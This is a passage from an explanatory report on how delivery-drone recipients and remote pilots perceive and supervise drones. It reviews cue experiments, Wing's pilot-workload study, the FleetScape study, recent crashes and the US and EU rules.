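The researchers also asked when people would feel certain enough to approach the drop-off spot. Most recipients would wait until the drone had gone if there was no cue, but with a cue most would approach earlier, some even before the package was on the ground.

Most bystanders would wait for the drone to leave before crossing the drop-off spot, but cues made more of them willing to cross early. The projection had the largest share of people willing to cross before the package came down, although its ring was meant to keep people out. The arrow display had the largest share during take-off. The researchers suggest that people may have read the upward arrow as a signal to go ahead, like an arrow painted on a road. Some bystanders wanted to fetch the package.

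One of the statements recipients rated was "The cues made me feel certain to approach the drop-off spot", and they agreed with it most for the projection. The researchers treated agreement as a sign of a convincing cue. But a person near a descending drone can be wrong to feel certain about approaching, and a cue that only made people overconfident would also have scored well.

A comment in *DroDelivery* shows how a recipient could be certain about what a drone's lights mean and still be wrong. The recipient said that the rotor lights made them confident to "only approach once lights stabilized". But the lights also became steady after the drop-off, when the drone was preparing to take off, so someone following that rule would walk towards the drone just before it left.

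Participants suggested telling people what to do as well as what the drone is doing. For example, the drone could project a cross on the ground until it is safe to approach. The researchers also recommend this but have not yet tested it. The recipient's phone could also give instructions, such as "Please stay back. We'll tell you when you can collect your package."

### Feeling certain and being right

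To help a drone, a recipient has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and respond in time. These studies mostly measured whether people felt certain, found the drone predictable or trusted it. None of the simulated drones made a mistake that participants had to catch. In the augmented reality experiment, the drone needed help, but the researchers didn't report how quickly or how well people gave it.

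The ratings may not measure separate things. In the two larger video studies, people who felt less uncertain also found the cues more understandable, predictable and trustworthy. The correlations with uncertainty ranged from −0.75 to −0.87, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Lingam and colleagues take this to mean that the other ratings can help explain uncertainty. But people may also have formed one general impression of each video and based all their ratings on it.

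The comparison with no cue is also biased in favour of the cues. Participants in the recipient survey first read that the study was about using visual cues to reduce uncertainty. They then had to rate how clear "the cues" were, even in videos where the only cue was the drone's own movement, so low scores for those videos were to be expected. Comparisons between the three visual cues are more reliable because the same questions made sense for all of them.

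Participants also watched the videos full-screen with the sound on and had to pass attention checks, so a signal that works for them may not help someone who is busy on a laptop. A circle on the lawn or a light on the drone can help people understand the situation only if they are already looking outside.

What people asked for was only a partial guide to what worked:

| What people asked for | What the experiments found |
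|---|---|
| A curved approach (one expert) | Less uncertainty and more trust than with an approach from overhead |
| Lights, because they are familiar (experts) | Better than no cue, but worse than the arrow display |
| A marked landing spot (experts and the public) | The most popular cue, but some people would approach too early |
| Little control over the drone (the public) | More trust when people helped to choose a spot than when the drone flew away |
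| Messages on a phone (the public) | The experiments included none |

People can't easily foresee how a light will look on a drone 7 metres above them, or that a reassuring signal might tempt them to walk under it. Their apparent change of mind about control is easier to explain. They rejected flying the drone in the interviews, but in the experiment they approved a landing spot, which is much less demanding, and they would otherwise have lost the package.

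The same group carried out all of these studies, so the results are also not fully independent. The virtual reality experiment and the two larger video studies showed the same design of drone hovering at the same height and distance in much the same park. If something about that simulation made landing look clumsy or lights hard to see, it could have affected several results. A study by another group with a different drone would be a stronger test than another video study with the same one.

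A test of control would need to include some deliveries in which the drone makes a mistake, such as projecting the circle around a sleeping dog. Participants would have a stop button and would talk on the phone during half of the deliveries. The researchers could count how many people stopped the drone before the package came down, and how many stopped it when nothing was wrong. A cue that made people feel certain but less likely to press the button would score well on the existing questionnaires but fail this test.

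## Commercial services: who supervises, what recipients can do, and what accidents show

In the augmented reality experiment, recipients could approve a landing spot with a thumbs-up. Customers of the big American delivery services can make choices only before take-off. After that, the company's software and staff control the flight.

### What customers can do, and when

Amazon's customers influence the delivery spot when they confirm it on their first order, and they have plenty of time then to consider trees, wires or a hot tub. Wing's and Zipline's instructions mostly cover what to do when the drone arrives, such as keeping pets away and being there on time.

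Once the drone is on its way, a customer can do almost nothing to change its flight. None of the three companies appears to offer a button that stops the descent, moves the delivery spot or warns the drone about a hazard. They also don't seem to use the confirmation step that Lingam and colleagues recommend, in which the drone delivers only after the recipient approves the spot.

Customers can still change conditions in the garden. For example, they can solve the problem of a dog there without the company's help by calling it indoors, if they notice it in time and realise that it matters.

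A customer might also stop a delivery by walking onto the lawn, because Amazon's drone checks for people and looks for another spot if the first isn't clear. This would be dangerous, since it works only if the drone's cameras detect the customer.

Phoning the company might not help much, even if the call reached the pilot. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wing's pilots had essentially two commands. They could pause the system so that no more drones left for deliveries, or they could order a drone to "land now", which happened very rarely. Pausing would not stop a drone already hovering over the dog, because drones in the air finish their deliveries. Ordering it to land could bring it down near the dog.

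Neither command moves the delivery to the driveway, so a recipient who could choose the driveway would be able to do something the pilots in this study could not. To offer that choice, a company would need drones that can carry out the command, as well as a new button in its app.

### An hour in the remote pilot's chair

Adams and colleagues, from Oregon State University, studied six of Wing's pilots at a Wing training facility. The pilots used Wing's delivery simulator to supervise flights over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. The area was larger than the one they covered at work and had more drones and more "nests", the bases where drones take off and land.

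Each pilot sat in front of two monitors. The left one showed Wing's drones and a short weather report. The right one showed a chat window and a map of crewed aircraft, based on the positions that aircraft broadcast by radio (a system called ADS-B). Pilots had to pause deliveries if a crewed aircraft flew too low and too close, or if the weather became unsuitable.

A trial lasted 60 minutes and had six parts of ten minutes each, always in the same order:

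1. Normal operations.
2. One crewed aircraft comes near.
3. Normal operations.
4. Two crewed aircraft come near.
5. Normal operations.
6. The weather turns bad.

The researchers designed the encounters with aircraft so that pilots had to pay attention but didn't need to pause deliveries. The bad weather did require a pause.

Each of the six pilots first did a trial with a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight. Three pilots had 10 nests and the other three had 24. Later the same day, all six did a trial with 24 nests and a target of 80 to 100 drones. The average number in flight in that trial was only 76. It fell from about 90 in the first week of the study to 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

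The pilots wore a chest strap, an eye tracker, a microphone and armbands. An algorithm used signals such as heart rate, breathing, pupil size, voice and muscle activity to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers treat scores below 20 as too little work and scores of 60 or more as overload.

| | 10 nests, few drones | 24 nests, few drones | 24 nests, many drones |
|---|---|---|---|
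| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Estimated workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

More than doubling the number of drones made almost no difference to estimated workload. The only statistically significant effect was a very small rise late in the part with two crewed aircraft.

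### Why more drones added so little work

The eye-tracking data suggest an explanation. When pilots looked at the four displays, they spent 71% of the time on the map of crewed aircraft and only 24% on Wing's own drones. The number of crewed aircraft over Dallas doesn't depend on how many packages Wing delivers, so most of the pilots' work stayed the same.

In the trial with many drones, pilots looked at the drone display for about 18% of the time that the eye tracker recorded. Divided evenly among 76 drones, that is about 8 seconds of attention per drone for each hour of flight, or less than 1.5 seconds for a ten-minute delivery. These figures are rough because a pilot can see several drones on the map at once, but customers shouldn't assume that someone is watching their delivery.

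Before the trials, the researchers had predicted workload with a formula in which each additional drone adds less work than the one before:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, a is the workload of watching one drone, n is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. The rate r sets how fast workload grows, and the researchers chose 0.5. Going from 29 drones, the average of the two smaller trials, to 76 should then raise the workload of watching them by about 18%, but estimated workload rose by about 1%.

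The full model also predicted an average workload of 78 with few drones and 92 with many, which would mean overload in both cases. The sensor-based estimate was about 29. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the modelling tool, which other researchers had built for different kinds of work. The difference is so large that the sensor estimates also need independent support.

The pilots' own ratings provide some evidence that the work is light, but less than the table suggests. Pilots rated seven kinds of effort from 1 to 7, and the researchers expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum of 49, so the lowest possible score is 14%, not 0. The seven kinds included speaking and moving the whole body, which the job hardly requires, so the average understates the hardest part of the work. With 10 nests and few drones, for example, pilots rated their mental effort at 38%, compared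 with 24% overall.

The order of the trials is a bigger problem. Every pilot did the trial with many drones second, after an hour of practice with the same displays and sequence of events. Many said the first trial felt harder at the beginning because they didn't know what to expect. If practice made the work easier and extra drones made it harder, the two effects could have cancelled out. Half of the pilots should have started with many drones.

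### The change that most pilots missed

The awareness scores are high, but most of the questions were easy to get right. During each ten-minute part, pilots had to name the crewed aircraft behaving most erratically. They also had to say whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes, and whether they expected its operability to change in the next two.

In four of the six parts, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the map as an answer to the first question. The right answer to the other two questions was always "no", although in the last part "no" counted only if the pilot had already paused deliveries for the weather. Someone who named any aircraft and always said "no" would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right (78%). The scores of 93% to 96% are higher than that by only a few questions.

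The weather questions were the most important because the weather was the only event that required pilots to act. The weather report changed a little over two minutes into the last part. In their first trial, four of the six pilots answered incorrectly more than two minutes after the change because they hadn't noticed it or hadn't reacted to it. Three were still wrong at the eight-minute mark, nearly six minutes after the change. In total, pilots correctly answered only 5 of the 12 first-trial questions that depended on noticing the weather.

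They did much better in the second trial, when they knew what to expect. The change may also have been unusually easy to miss because the weather report was plain text on a slide, whereas pilots normally use live weather tools. The researchers thought better briefings would have helped.

Still, this is what the out-of-the-loop argument predicts. The bad weather arrived after pilots had gone about 52 minutes without needing to intervene. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, people could watch effectively for only about half an hour. Estimated workload had also gradually fallen from one period of normal operations to the next. Boredom may be a greater danger for pilots like these than having too many drones to supervise.

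### Wing's part in the study

Wing supplied the pilots, the building, the simulator and the operating procedures, and its staff triggered the encounters with crewed aircraft. Wing has a financial interest in the result, because deliveries become cheaper when each pilot can supervise more drones. However, NASA funded the study, and the authors all worked at Oregon State.

Because Wing was involved, the study tested working pilots on a version of their real job, which is better evidence than testing students on a game. But it shows how well Wing's pilots do with Wing's software when the drones work properly. It doesn't cover pilots from other companies or drones that need help.

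Adams and colleagues tested six men, in a fixed order of trials, on a simulator in which no drone broke down. This is too little evidence for their claim that the results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance. Their statistical power calculation, which gave an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, applies to interactions between factors and doesn't rule out an effect of practice.

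The team planned a second phase to vary factors it expected to make the work harder, such as the size of the area and the density of drones. No results from it appear to have been published. Adams's July 2025 talk at a NASA research centre covered only the first phase, according to the meeting summary of the m:N Working Group (2025), which studies how a few people can supervise many aircraft. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* (October 2025) also describes only the first set of findings. In the meantime, the team published Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues' *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025), a three-page conference paper.

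### When 15 drones are harder than 76

The six professional pilots in the FleetScape experiment had far fewer drones and found them harder to follow. Xu and colleagues gave the pilots a headset showing a miniature 3D model of a city centre, where 5, 10 or 15 drones were inspecting five buildings. The pilots had seven minutes to inspect as much of the buildings as possible without an accident.

Their understanding of the mission fell as the fleet grew. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.85 with 5 drones, 0.71 with 10 and 0.58 with 15. The researchers measured it by asking how many buildings had finished surfaces.

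Perception, by contrast, rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Xu and colleagues credit the display, but the question may also have become easier. Participants had to say which buildings had drones working on them, and with 15 drones and five buildings, "all of them" was a good guess.

The pilots' awareness of the drones themselves matters more for safety. This covered which drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop soon. It dropped from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, and then hardly changed. Xu and colleagues regard 5 to 10 drones as a practical range, but most of the drop occurred within that range. One pilot said 5 would be comfortable in the real world, while 10 would be "pushing it".

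These averages come from six people whose scores varied widely, and the researchers call the study exploratory. The contrast with Wing's pilots is still large, and differences between the two jobs could explain it.

| | Wing's simulator | FleetScape |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per pilot | About 30, then 76 | 5, 10 and 15 |
| Pilot's job | Watch air traffic and weather, pause deliveries | Launch, reroute and sometimes fly drones |
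| When a drone has a problem | The software deals with it | The pilot may have to take over |
| Effect of adding drones | Little more for the pilot to do | More satellite-positioning failures to handle |
| Workload | Flat | Rose from 4.2 to 6.3 out of 10 |

In FleetScape, the chance of positioning errors grew with the number of drones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of watching more drones from the effect of solving more problems.

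Researchers estimate how many drones one person can supervise using fan-out, which is the time a drone can work alone divided by the time a person needs to spend on it. If a drone works for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person can keep about ten going. Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out of 10.6 for their system and treat it as an upper limit, since real drones would probably need more help. A delivery drone that almost never needs help has a very high fan-out, so something else, such as air traffic, limits how many drones a pilot can supervise.

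Other work by Adams's group also suggests that the number of aircraft is a poor guide to how difficult supervision is. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that certified pilots in a simulated wildfire managed to supervise four large uncrewed aircraft while taking instructions by radio, even in complex situations. Their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially two arriving at once from distant places. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, describes military field studies in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots. The person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

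Adams told the working group that communication had affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft had. Wing's pilots had hardly any communication to handle in the simulator. They didn't speak to staff at the nests and only had to monitor the chat window.

This matters for any plan to connect recipients with the remote pilot. If one pilot supervises 76 drones in the air and each flight takes ten minutes, the drones make about 456 deliveries an hour. In the earlier worked example, about 219 of every 10,000 deliveries produced an alert. At that rate, the pilot would have to deal with about ten customers an hour. At two minutes each, they would take up a third of the pilot's time, mostly for false alarms.

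A company could avoid this by sending the customer's answer straight to the drone's software. It could also give difficult cases to a second person. NASA researchers plan something similar for their own flights, where an operator would hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague who can concentrate on it.

### The crash in Huntington Woods

On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone crashed in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, just after delivering shampoo, according to Javed and Austin (2026) in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage*. The fullest account is in The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. According to its entry, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, the drone hit the cable as it climbed away, lost a propeller and came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed. It became tangled in power lines, and the electricity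 company briefly cut power to the nearby home to remove the drone.

The crash injured nobody on the ground, as Carmody (2026) reports in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*.

News reports differ on what the drone hit. Javed and Schwartz (2026) name a fiber-optic cable in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, while Betz (2026) mentions power lines in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*. Both could be right if the drone struck the cable and then fell into the power lines.

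The resident may well have known about the cable, since people tend to know which wires cross their own garden. But the resident had no way of seeing the drone's planned route and, after it had come down safely, had no reason to expect it to hit the cable on the way up.

The customer probably had no time to act either. To take an invented example, a drone climbing from 4 metres at 2 metres per second would reach a cable 8 metres up in 2 seconds. No realistic figures would leave time to find a phone. Without a stop button, a customer who saw the danger could only have shouted.

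The company should have used the resident's knowledge before the first delivery. When customers confirm their delivery point, the app could ask, "Are there any wires above this spot?" Answering would take a few seconds, with no drone waiting overhead. The company could also learn about a new cable that its maps don't show yet.

Whether this would have prevented the crash depends on the cause, which investigators have not established. The cable may have been missing from the model of fixed obstacles that Amazon's software uses to plan flights, or the drone may have strayed from its planned path. Its sensors may also have failed to detect such a thin cable. A question about wires would help most if the cable was missing from the model.

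Reports differ slightly on the NTSB's role. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says that both the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the NTSB are investigating, while The Machine Record says that the FAA is investigating and the NTSB is gathering information.

The crash also happened in a phase that counts as nearly the end of the delivery in the experiments. Once the package is on the ground, the recipient has a reason to walk towards it, just as the drone above starts to climb. Participants in the video studies suggested telling recipients to stay back, which would protect them from a falling drone as well as from its propellers.

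A message to the customer's phone would not have protected the neighbour, who hadn't ordered anything and whose roof was damaged.

### The package in the pool

In August 2026, a delivery drone dropped a package into a swimming pool in Texas. This was a much smaller failure, and a customer's knowledge could be more useful here, because residents know where their pool is and, unlike a dog, it stays in one place.

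It is unclear why the package ended up there, and what the customer could have done depends on the cause. If the saved delivery point was too close to the water, the customer could have chosen a better one before ordering. If the drone drifted, or mistook the water for a flat surface, the customer would have had to notice this during the hover and stop the delivery, which current services don't seem to allow.

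Nobody can intervene once the drone has released the package. A package dropped from 4 metres, roughly the height from which Amazon's drones deliver, reaches the ground or water in about 0.9 seconds.

The same question applies to the earlier case in which an Amazon drone dropped a package into a hot tub. A photo of the garden with the delivery point marked would let customers catch this kind of mistake days before the delivery. Only a check shortly before delivery could catch a paddling pool that someone put out later.

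Neither accident shows how often recipients could help. Reporters write about crashed drones and wet packages, but no one records the deliveries that went smoothly because a recipient prevented a problem, such as by moving a dog out of the way. To know whether a stop button would prevent more harm than it caused, a company would have to count both the accidents the button prevented and the deliveries it interrupted unnecessarily.

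### What the rules require

*GURU* explains that American rules for small drones normally allow a person to fly, be the responsible pilot for, or act as visual observer for only one aircraft at a time. Supervising more requires a waiver. Delivery companies have obtained various special permissions. For example, the FAA allowed Wing to fly beyond the pilot's sight without visual observers, according to AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*. Wing relies instead on the positions that other aircraft broadcast and on technology that detects and avoids them.

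Proposed rules known as Part 108 would make such flights routine. They were still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A federal office that reviews regulations had been examining them since 10 July. The FAA had already missed its first deadline, which was to publish the proposal by September 2024. It published it in August 2025.

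The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be in charge of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and step in when necessary. Both would work for the company, and the proposal gives recipients no part in supervising the flight. These roles could still change in the final version.

The proposed Part 108 could also change what the people supervising drones need to watch. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to delivery drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. These aircraft would not appear on a map like the one Wing's pilots spent most of their time watching. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January, and that a government audit later found gaps in its planning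 for avoiding collisions.

In the European Union, a delivery flight beyond the pilot's sight usually needs an authorisation from a national aviation authority, based on an assessment of the flight's risks. The main drone regulation, 2019/947, requires the operator to name a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous flight, the operator must instead assign each of the pilot's duties to someone.

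The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. By that definition, a drone that a pilot can order to land is not flying autonomously, even if it does everything else by itself. A company that advertises "autonomous delivery" may therefore be using the word differently from the law, and a customer who takes it literally could conclude that nobody can stop the drone.

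European law counts people as "uninvolved" if they are not taking part in the drone operation or don't know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. A recipient who has read the instructions might count as involved, while a neighbour would not. This distinction concerns how much protection people on the ground need, and doesn't give the recipient any authority over the drone.

A company could still ask a customer whether the grass is clear, but under either set of rules it would presumably remain responsible for what the drone did in response.
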